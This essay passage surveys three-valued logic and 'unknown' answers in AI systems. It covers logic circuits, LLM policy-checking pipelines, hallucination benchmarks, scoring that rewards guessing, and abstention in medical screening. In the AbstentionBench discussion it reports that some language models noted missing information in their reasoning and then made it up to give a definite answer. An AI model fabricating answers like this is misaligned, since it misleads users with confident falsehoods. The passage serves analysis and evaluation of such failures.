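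Matheu and colleagues give each condition a probability of being T, F or U. Counting T as 1, U as 0 and F as −1, they pass two numbers through the circuit, the average value m and the average squared value q. A condition that is certainly U has m = 0 and q = 0, while one that is equally likely to be T or F has m = 0 and q = 1. The probability of T is (m + q)/2, which is 0 in the first case and ½ in the second, so the planner gets no credit for leaving conditions unknown.

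The formulas for combining these numbers assume that the two inputs to a gate are independent. In the paper's worked example, the same reading enters the circuit in two places, so the assumption fails. If a condition is T with probability 0.8 and otherwise F, the formulas give "p AND p" a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.8. This is Dubois's objection to truth tables in another form. The results are exact once every condition has a definite value of T, F or U.

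In simulation, the method planned a task in which a robot arm picks up a part, shows it to a scanner and drops it in a bin. The calculation took 4.7 minutes and gave a 0.9998 probability that the plan would satisfy the rule. In a second task, the arm had to sort parts while a person sometimes reached into one of the bins, so the program replanned at every step. Each plan took 2.4 to 3.5 seconds, but a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so planning was about 50 to 70 times too slow for a real robot. The arm finished its task, but the verdict on the safety rule was still U at the end, and the calculated probability that the arm hadn't violated the rule was about 0.80. That run would count as safe only under a policy that accepts U as well as T.

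### Learning K3 from examples

These circuits are built from gates, but Li (2026), in *THEIA*, tested whether a network of ordinary neurons could learn Kleene's tables from examples alone. In each example, the network receives two numbers and combines them by an operation such as addition. It then compares the result with a third number, checks whether the result belongs to a given set, and joins the two truth values with AND, OR, IF or "if and only if". Each input has a 15 per cent chance of being missing, and K3 determines the correct answer.

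The four connectives have nine table entries each and NOT has three, for a total of 39. The network has no NOT, so Li tests NOT as "IF x THEN F", which has the same table. In all five training runs, the network scored above 99 per cent on every entry. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, did the same in three runs with suitable settings. Li therefore doesn't present learning K3 as a special ability of the new design.

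Scores above 99 per cent still leave some errors, whereas a correct truth table makes none. The average score over all entries was 99.88 per cent. If errors at that rate were independent, evaluating a rule with 100 connectives would produce at least one error about 11 per cent of the time. The lowest score was for F OR F, which involves no unknowns but was rare in training.

The network also learned K3's limitations. If one of the first two numbers is missing, the training labels mark "the result is in the set" as U, even when the set contains every possible result and so the statement must be true. Li's network also learned only to pass unknowns along, which is easier than recognizing them, because a special marker identifies the missing inputs.

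Li then looked for where the network carries this information, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. The network has four stages, for arithmetic, comparison, set membership and logic. Li trained one set of probes to predict whether any input was missing and another to predict the final verdict.

| Stage | "Is any input missing?" | Best possible | Final verdict |
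|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.9% |
| Comparison | 91.1% | 90.8% | 67.2% |
| Set membership | 90.8% | 90.8% | 69.7% |
| Logic | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% |

The middle column is the best score a probe could expect from the inputs that have reached that stage. The third number, for example, hasn't reached the arithmetic stage, so a probe there can't detect whether it is missing. The probes score close to these limits (the small excess at the comparison stage may be noise), so each stage keeps nearly all the available information about missing inputs. The probes can read the verdict only at the end. Before that, they score below 73.4 per cent, which is what a guesser would get by knowing whether the verdict was U and answering T whenever it wasn't.

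Much of this pattern follows from the network's design, as Li acknowledges, so it does not by itself show that the network delays its verdict until the evidence is complete. The connective enters only at the logic stage, and whether a rule is true depends on whether it uses AND or OR. The transformer receives everything at once, and its verdict was already 99.9 per cent readable at the fourth of its eight layers. A network can therefore compute K3 correctly without leaving the verdict until the end.

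A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Li checked this with activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. The two runs were identical except that the first computed T OR F, which is T, and the second computed U OR F, which is U. When Li replaced the comparison stage's output in the first run with the output from the second, the verdict changed from T to U in all 4,898 pairs. Patching from U AND T into T AND T had the same effect in all 4,719 pairs. The unknown therefore reaches the logic stage through the comparison stage's output, not by another route.

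This method can't test the entries where a known value overrides an unknown one, such as T OR U. When one input to OR is T, the verdict is T whatever the other input is, so copying in a U would change nothing, whichever route the network used. These entries distinguish strong Kleene logic from the weak version, and how the network handles them internally is still an open question.

Li reports 99.96 per cent accuracy on chains of 500 steps after training on chains of five, but this result is for addition modulo 3, not K3. A long chain of ANDs is too easy a test because a single F makes the whole chain false. In an earlier experiment with chains of comparisons, the first step that mattered determined the result in 99.6 per cent of cases. Li therefore switched to addition modulo 3, in which the total returns to 0 after 2 and every step matters.

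That operation has no "unknown". If 0 stands for U, 1 for T and 2 for F, then U plus T is T, but T plus T is F, so a settled result changes from T to F when the unknown turns out to be T. The experiment instead tests whether a network can repeat a small exact step hundreds of times without drifting. Rounding the running total to one of three values after each step helps a great deal because it stops small errors from building up. A transformer with the same rounding reached 99.24 per cent accuracy, while simpler networks fell to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

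## Language models as sources of true, false and unknown

Li's network learned to pass unknowns along, but its missing inputs were marked with a special marker. A customer's email to a lender has no such markers, so a system has to determine which facts the email establishes, which it rules out and which it leaves open. Several recent systems use language models for this step and then combine the answers with a logic.

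### A policy turned into questions

Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, built a system that uses K3 to answer questions about written policies. It works in five steps:

1. A program checks whether the customer's question is about the policy at all, and returns "irrelevant" if it isn't.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, splits the policy into yes-or-no questions.
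3. The same model joins those questions into a formula with AND, OR and NOT. It writes several versions, and the program keeps the shortest one from the largest group of logically equivalent formulas.
4. A much smaller model compares each question with what the customer has written. It returns T if the text implies "yes", F if the text implies "no", and U otherwise.
5. K3 evaluates the formula. T means "yes", F means "no", and U makes the system ask a follow-up question.

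Suppose a lender lets customers who are not in arrears pause their repayments if they have lost their job or are on sick leave. A customer writes that she lost her job in March and asks whether she can pause. The model produces three questions: has she lost her job (Q1), is she on sick leave (Q2), and is she in arrears (Q3)? Her message makes Q1 true and leaves the other two unknown.

(Q1 OR Q2) AND NOT Q3 = (T OR U) AND NOT U = T AND U = U

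To choose a follow-up question, the program discards every part of the formula that is already T or F. "Q1 OR Q2" is T, so the program discards it, along with the question about sick leave. Only Q3 is left, so the system asks whether she is in arrears. If she isn't, the formula becomes T and the answer is "yes"; otherwise, the answer is "no".

Using K3 has saved the customer a pointless question, but the method doesn't always keep the number of questions to a minimum. It picks the first open question nearest the top of the formula. If the customer had mentioned none of the three facts, the first question would have been about her job, although one about arrears might have settled the matter at once. The method can also produce a question whose answer makes no difference, because K3 sometimes returns U even when every way of filling in the unknowns gives the same result.

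The researchers tested the system on ShARC, a collection of 32,436 dialogue items based on 948 extracts from government websites. For each item, a system has to choose between "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and a follow-up question. The table compares its accuracy with that of some earlier systems, which were trained on thousands of ShARC examples.

| System | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
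| BiAE | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| DGM | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| DISCERN | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Erwin and colleagues | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| EMT | 73.2% | 69.1% |

The system placed fourth out of eleven, which is respectable given that its language model was given only 20 worked examples. But the small model that supplies T, F and U was trained on ShARC data, so the system as a whole used more training data than "few-shot" implies. Its score also fell 8.8 points between the development set and the test set, while none of the others fell more than five. Some of its design choices may have suited the development set in particular.

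Llama 3 70B was better at writing the formula than at choosing the questions. On 193 policies with hand-written formulas, it produced an equivalent formula about 92 per cent of the time when it was given the questions, and between 40 and 45 per cent of the time when it had to write them too. Some of the mismatches in the second case may be harmless, since different questions can express the same policy. In a sample of 160 errors from the complete system, the researchers traced 29 per cent to the formula, 28 per cent to the small model's truth values and 19 per cent to the questions.

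Checking whether the formulas agreed would have caught few of these errors. The language model's three formulas were equivalent in 97.5 per cent of the cases the system got right and in 87.4 per cent of those it got wrong. If the system had abstained whenever the formulas differed, its accuracy would have risen only from 78.6 to 80.4 per cent.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses a similar division of work to review non-disclosure agreements. Language models answer narrow questions about the contract's clauses, and a program applies the company's rules to the answers. The company can inspect, update and test its rules without changing the models.

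### Asking a model to verify and to refute

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), Allen, Chhikara and colleagues extend a method they first published in 2025. They ask a language model whether it can verify each statement and, separately, whether it can refute it.

| Can verify | Can refute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | T |
| No | Yes | F |
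| No | No | U |
| Yes | Yes | B ("both") |

These are Belnap's four values, but they come from one model's two answers instead of reports from several sources. Either answer can also be "undefined" because of a technical failure, such as a lost connection or a reply in the wrong format.

The logic that combines the values is AC, the philosopher Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, rather than K3. Its tables for AND, OR and NOT match Belnap's unless one of the answers is undefined. In that case the result is also undefined, as in the weak Kleene tables.

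Allen and colleagues chose AC partly because, like Belnap's logic, it keeps a contradiction about one statement from spreading to others. AC also has a proof procedure that is sound (it derives only what follows from the premises) and complete (it can derive everything that follows). They prove that the procedure remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values of the basic statements. The proof requires those values to stay fixed, so the program stores the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it. The theorem does not guarantee that these verdicts are correct, and a wrong one stays in the store until somebody clears it.

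AC is a worse choice than K3 for missing answers, because one failed connection makes a conjunction undefined even if the model has refuted the other part. None of the 14,400 test evaluations produced an undefined answer, so this problem never arose, and the tests could not show any difference between AC and Belnap's logic. Both logics also give the odd result that B AND U is F.

The researchers tested the two questions on single statements, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. The baseline asked each model once whether the answer was true or false. Scores are macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on the true and the false answers; a perfect score is 1. The two-question method abstained on U and B, so its score covers only the remaining cases.

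| Models and test | One question | Two questions | Coverage with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| Larger models, SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| Smaller models, GPQA | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| Smaller models, SimpleQA | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

As with the ternary circuits, only one side of this comparison, the two-question method, could skip hard cases. It does seem to have abstained on the right ones. If we treat the larger models' scores as rough accuracy rates, and assume that both methods do equally well on the cases that the two-question method answered, the single question was right on only about 54 per cent of the rest, barely better than chance. But a lender might find the same cases by repeating the single question and abstaining when the answers differ. The two-question method uses about twice as many tokens as the single question,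 so it needs to outperform that alternative.

The models abstained for different reasons. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models both verified and refuted (B) 59.0 per cent of the answers, and did neither for only 0.1 per cent. The Claude models did both for 19.6 per cent and neither for 30.4 per cent. Allen and colleagues take B as a sign of real inconsistency in a model's knowledge. But the prompts may be partly responsible, because the refutation prompt in that style tells the model to argue that the answer is wrong, and a model that follows instructions too readily could do so for a correct answer.

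In a demonstration, the researchers gave the system 200 facts about drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. The program derived 712 new statements, asked GPT-4o about each, and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as "nonaddictive". This is a useful way to find bad rules, but an obscure error would have been a harder test, since GPT-4o was bound to identify opioids as addictive.

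### Checking a chatbot's answer against a policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which an expert can correct. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, compares the translations and checks the conclusion against the policy.

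In the researchers' example, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, in blocks of five, to cover up to half of the price, but the discount then falls to 25 per cent. Tax adds 10 per cent to whatever they spend. The chatbot tells a visitor over 65 that her $35.40 isn't enough to visit in the low season.

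Without credits, she pays $37.50 less 40 per cent, plus $10. That comes to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125. She can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. She spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so she can get in.

The solver therefore finds one completion in which the chatbot's "no" is right and one in which it is wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the "no" as correct. The service's result, "satisfiable", is better but still too favorable to the chatbot, because the visitor asked whether she *can* get in, and nothing stops her from buying credits. The service treats whether she buys them as a missing fact, although it is her choice.

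There are seven possible results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion is true in every completion that fits the policy and the premises |
| Invalid | It is false in every such completion |
| Satisfiable | It is true in some and false in others |
| Impossible | No completion fits, because the premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
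| No translation | The models can't express the answer in the policy's vocabulary |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

The first three are T, F and U, but the logic is supervaluation rather than K3, because the solver considers whole completions. The last three are also reasons to return U, but they concern the translation, not the facts of the case. By default, all three translations must support a claim before it gets a verdict. AWS marks content below the threshold as ambiguous to avoid a potentially incorrect result (*Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*).

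Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.2 per cent and a recall of 15.6 per cent, where recall is the share of correct answers that the service approved. In an updated paper with the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4 per cent and a recall of 14.9 per cent. The updated test included 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on incorrect ones. LINC, in the last row, is an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

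| Method | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Soundness | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

"Soundness" here has a different meaning from the one in logic. It is 1 minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, including those where the service approved nothing. A service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. The service approved only 10.6 per cent of the answers, and about one approval in eighteen was wrong.

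That last figure depends on what proportion of the answers the service checks are wrong. A third of the test answers were wrong, but if a chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time, only 0.6 per cent of approvals would be wrong at the same error rates. For the three judges, the figure would be 0.9 per cent, and they would approve more than twice as many correct answers. Whether the service is worth its extra abstentions therefore depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. The researchers also made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing a "yes", and a real chatbot's mistakes may be harder to catch.

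The benefit of requiring three matching translations is less clear than it appears from the soundness figures. In the 2025 test, the requirement cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 but also cut correct ones from 332 to 163, so the share of approvals that were wrong rose slightly, from 6.2 to 7.4 per cent. In the updated test, that share fell from 7.8 to 5.6 per cent.

Correcting the rules by hand may help more. After an expert spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, recall rose from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test had only 18 incorrect answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15 per cent. The expert had also seen some of the test questions while revising the rules.

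The service was also less likely than a language-model judge to approve an unsupported answer after repeated attempts. The researchers let a model revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using the feedback it received. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source documents. The service eventually approved an answer to one of them, while a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 approved answers to all fourteen.

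### Do models answer "unknown" when they should?

A logic can't correct a model that returns T or F when the evidence supports neither. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. One question is how much medicine to give a dog who was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but whose weight isn't stated. Others are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted the background information.

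They sorted the questions into six types. Three fit K3's U fairly well: questions whose answer nobody knows, questions about events after the model's training, and questions that lack a necessary detail. Questions with a false premise don't fit, because neither "yes" nor "no" would answer them. Questions of taste don't fit either. In the sixth type, the user's meaning is unclear, so the model has to identify the proposition before it can assign a value.

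The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. Some models wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse.

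These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring was also approximate, because a small language model identified the abstentions and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, whereas a program that uses K3 needs an unambiguous U.

A carefully written instruction increased abstention, which suggests that some of the failures come from default behavior rather than inability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

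More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In its tests of leading models in autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4 to 59 per cent.

Leading models can abstain, but they differ greatly in how often they do. The rate at which a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer doesn't show how often a user will see a wrong answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows. A model that knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, while one that knows 40 per cent and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest is wrong on 6 per cent. The rate also doesn't count needless abstentions, so a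 model that answered "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score of zero.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers score their models. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, so developers who compete on these benchmarks will favour models that guess.

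They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t, so the best strategy is Chow's rule, with points in place of costs.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains on all 40.

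| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 64 | 60 |
| t = 0.5 (an error costs 1 point) | 28 | 60 |
| t = 0.75 (an error costs 3 points) | −44 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little good if all the other benchmarks kept rewarding guesses.

AbstentionBench offers some support for their diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each training stage and found that abstention got worse at the stage that rewards answers a program can check. But penalties only help a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is 90 per cent confident in guesses that are right 10 per cent of the time will keep guessing at either threshold in the table. Users may also prefer a confident answer to "I don't know",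 which would give developers who want to keep them a reason to allow guessing, whatever the benchmarks reward.

New penalties won't help if the answer key contains guesses. Erwin and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the supposed errors they inspected were borderline cases in which their system's reply could count as correct. Several benchmark questions concerned a tax exemption for goods sold to charities. The customer hadn't mentioned a charity, so the system asked whether the buyer was one. The answer key was written as if the buyer were a charity, so the benchmark counted asking as an error every time.

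## Answering "unknown" as a safety behaviour

If a wrong verdict can do harm, a system that answers U whenever it might be wrong looks safer than one that always gives a verdict. Researchers and a standards body have proposed this behaviour in several forms, from a mathematical guarantee to a one-sentence principle.

### Learning with a limited number of don't-knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes the strictest form. A learner receives one question at a time and must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it is then given the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the questions. Without that bound, a learner could avoid every error by always saying "I don't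 know".

In one example, a bar has one regular who starts fights and another who prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are.

Suppose the regulars are Dan, Eva and Finn. We can write the six hypotheses as pairs, where DE means "Dan starts fights and Eva prevents them". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far and answers only when all of them agree. In this run, DE is true.

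| Who is in the bar | Hypotheses left | Those that predict a fight | Answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | DE, DF, ED, EF, FD, FE | DE, DF | U | Fight |
| Eva, Finn | DE, DF | None | No fight | No fight |
| Dan, Eva | DE, DF | DF | U | No fight |
| Dan, Finn | DE | DE | Fight | Fight |

The learner was right about Eva and Finn although that group had never come up. Each don't-know removes at least one hypothesis, because the hypotheses disagreed and some of them must have been wrong. Six hypotheses therefore allow at most five don't-knows. With 20 regulars the limit is 379, while a learner that memorized each group separately might need over a million. The method is supervaluation with hypotheses in place of completions, because the inputs are all known and the rule is not.

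For other rules the bound is too large to be useful. Suppose a program has to learn which of 20 documents a lender requires for approval. The lender requires all 20, but every applicant so far has had exactly ten in order. Each refusal shows that those ten are not enough, but some other ten might be. The program must therefore answer U for every new set of ten, and there are 184,756 such sets. Li and colleagues note that for rules of this kind with n conditions, the number of don't-knows required can grow at least as fast as 2^(n/2). A learner that may guess "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 21 here, all of them wrongful refusals. If the lender can tolerate that many, a program that guesses is the better choice.

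Noise also increases the number of "don't know" answers. To learn a single unknown probability to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the method needs 738 of them. The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the true rule is among the hypotheses. If Finn starts fights as well as Dan, none of the six pairs is right, and after seeing Dan cause a fight, the learner confidently but wrongly predicts a quiet evening with Finn.

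### From unanimity to a principle

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same rule to a fixed set of training examples. Its program translates questions about US geography into database queries. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting the known ones, because every translation scheme that fits the three examples gives the same result. The program compares two suitably random schemes instead of listing them all, since those two disagree with probability 1 whenever the full set does.

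After training on 600 questions, the program correctly translated 59 per cent of 280 new ones and gave no answer to the rest, so it got none wrong. The best ordinary system was right on 91.1 per cent. The theorem behind the method assumes that the true scheme is among those considered. That wasn't the case for these questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the program's perfect record. With about 165 answers and no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

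The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, made abstention part of its plans for controlling advanced AI. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data leave a case open, and then ask a person. They illustrate it with a parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photos of Soviet tanks had been taken in sunshine, and the network had learned to recognize bright pictures. A system that kept both hypotheses, "tank type" and "brightness", would answer U for an American tank on a sunny day.

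MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, lists this as a way to increase safety by reducing autonomy. Taylor and colleagues regard "knows what it knows" learning as a precedent but not a solution. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a variant that drops the assumption about the true rule can require exponentially many answers from the user. They also reject the 95 per cent guarantee of conformal prediction as too weak for systems in which one error could be disastrous.

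The US standards institute NIST sets out a broader version in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Its principle of "knowledge limits" is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, or that a picture of a bird is too blurred for it to name the species. The principle doesn't specify how confident the system must be or what should happen after such a report.

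Under Lev Goukassian's ternary moral logic, a system would proceed, refuse or, when uncertain, pause and permanently record the pause. This is only a proposal, and no published test of it seems to exist.

### Five premises

Behind all of these is one argument. Wrong verdicts do harm, a system that abstains gives no wrong verdict, and so abstaining when in doubt prevents harm. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

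1. The system can tell when it doesn't know.
2. The U survives later steps and does not silently become a yes or a no.
3. There is a fallback that is safer than a guess.
4. The people or tests behind the fallback have the capacity to handle the cases, and do better than the system would have done.
5. Abstentions are rare enough for people to heed them, and do not fall unfairly on some groups.

The first two concern the software. The others concern the institution around it, and a developer can't establish them by improving the model.

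### Can the system tell?

Leading language models differ greatly in how often they guess. DeBonis's *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* reports that they do not admit uncertainty by default, though interventions can help. Better evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Many software products that examine photographs of the retina have a separate output for pictures too poor to judge.

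That output sometimes fails completely. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested one such product in ten Danish practices. The product never reported insufficient quality, although specialists judged 18.6 per cent of the images ungradable. In India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the software accepted 99.5 per cent of images, while human graders rejected 7.3 per cent of eyes. Other software rejects too many images. A review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a study in which the AI rejected 36 per cent of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16 per cent.

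A machine may be able to read a picture that a doctor can't, but the Danish figures are weak evidence for this. When Krogh and colleagues removed 62 ungradable images from their analysis, they removed only four of the software's errors, so it had been right on the other 58. But the software looks for red spots, and a blurred picture shows few, so it was likely to answer "no disease", which was correct for nearly all of these eyes. Only four of the images came from diseased eyes, and the software missed two of them. Four is too few to measure its accuracy on diseased eyes, but those are the cases the abstention exists for. A developer who wants to defend the first premise therefore has to test the U output on images that should trigger it, including enough from diseased eyes.

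### Does the "unknown" survive?

Some recent systems are designed to preserve "unknown" values. *ACaM* (2026), a tool for analysing the security of AI agents, evaluates conditions with Kleene's tables, and a condition that is never resolved to true or false stays "unknown" in the final result. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) has a rule that missing evidence alone can't cause a product to fail an engineering check, and another that optional observations can't cancel an unknown in a mandatory condition. The second rule prevents an agent from making up for a missing safety test by collecting easy evidence.

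Such rules preserve a U only within the program. The next system may have a form with only two boxes, or an SQL query that turns U into F and then negates it. Even if every program keeps all three values, someone must eventually choose between two actions, such as paying or not paying, or braking or not braking.

I don't think this refutes the premise, but it changes what we should ask for. Whoever chooses the action has to receive the U and the reason for it, and the record should show that the action followed a U. Anyone checking the record can then tell a refusal that followed a missing letter from one that followed a forged payslip.

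### Is there anything safer than a guess?

Khani and colleagues open with the example of a user who asks a program how many painkillers to take. "Don't know" is clearly better than a wrong number, but only because the user can read the packet or ask a pharmacist. A user who can do neither will probably guess, and may guess worse than the program would have.

The fallback can also get worse with time. A lender can leave an application open for a day with little harm, but after a month the applicant may have lost the house. A system that abstains therefore needs a deadline and a chosen action for cases still U at that point. For some systems, such as a vehicle at speed, the deadline is so short that it leaves hardly any time for a fallback.

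### Who handles the cases the system declines?

Many people never reach the fallback. In a Liberian screening programme described in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, staff referred 739 people to an eye clinic because the camera couldn't get a good picture or because something in the eye needed a closer look, and 218 of them (29.5 per cent) attended. In a trial with young people, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 22 per cent of the control group went to the eye doctor, compared with 16 of the 25 people (64 per cent) whom the AI had told they had signs of disease. An "unknown" result probably gives people less reason to go than a positive one, though the trial did not measure that.

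Patients who do attend need someone to see them. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* follows one programme in which the share of ungradable cases rose from 12.2 per cent in 2019 to 20.9 per cent in 2021, then fell to 7 per cent in 2023. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of screened cases that led to an in-person eye examination rose from 2.58 to 9.29 per cent. A clinic staffed for the 2019 rate would have had a long queue by 2021.

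The reviewers' accuracy matters as much as their number. In Chow's rule, the cost of abstaining includes the cost of errors made by whoever decides instead. The lender's threshold of 90 per cent, with an error costing 10 and a check costing 1, is right only if the check always gives the right answer. If a reviewer is wrong on 15 per cent of the referred cases, abstaining costs 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the threshold falls to 75 per cent. Reviewers see the hardest cases, so their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often they will be wrong on referred ones.

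Few operators measure the benefit of answering "unknown". *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a working system that abstains when the evidence for every label is too weak. The test set leaves out all cases whose true answer is "no determinable reason", so the developers can't measure the benefit of abstaining and make no claim about it.

### Who gets no answer?

A system can abstain in a way that helps most people and harms a minority. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid and no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

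Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or even fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent for the second-worst group, but only from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

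Dropping the least confident answers can make the rest less accurate. Suppose a model checks 100 payslips from small firms and gets 60 right. It is unsure about 40 of them, and 35 of those answers are right. If it abstains on those 40, it gives 60 verdicts, of which only 25 are right. Accuracy falls from 60 to 42 per cent because the model was most confident on the payslips where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

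Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. But this training requires data on each person's group, which lenders often lack or are not allowed to use.

Abstentions can also be more common for some patients than for others. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* finds that usable pictures become harder to get with age, and that cataracts and small pupils also make an answer less likely. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a trial of a newer version with a handheld camera, finds no bias by race, ethnicity or sex among 626 participants. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover age or cataracts, where the cause is in the eye rather than in the training data.

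It is much less clear how rare abstentions must be for people to heed them. The review of barriers gives a range of 3 to 24 per cent for ungradable images. At the upper end, staff may well come to treat abstentions as a nuisance, though none of these studies measured whether they do.

### An eye test that can decline to answer

The retinal system IDx-DR is the best case for answering "unknown" as a safety behaviour. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). IDx-DR became the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

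Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs. If the software rated them too poor, staff tried again, up to three attempts. If that failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts. If those failed too, the final result was "insufficient image quality". Experts at a separate reading centre, working from better photographs and scans, supplied the correct answers used for comparison.

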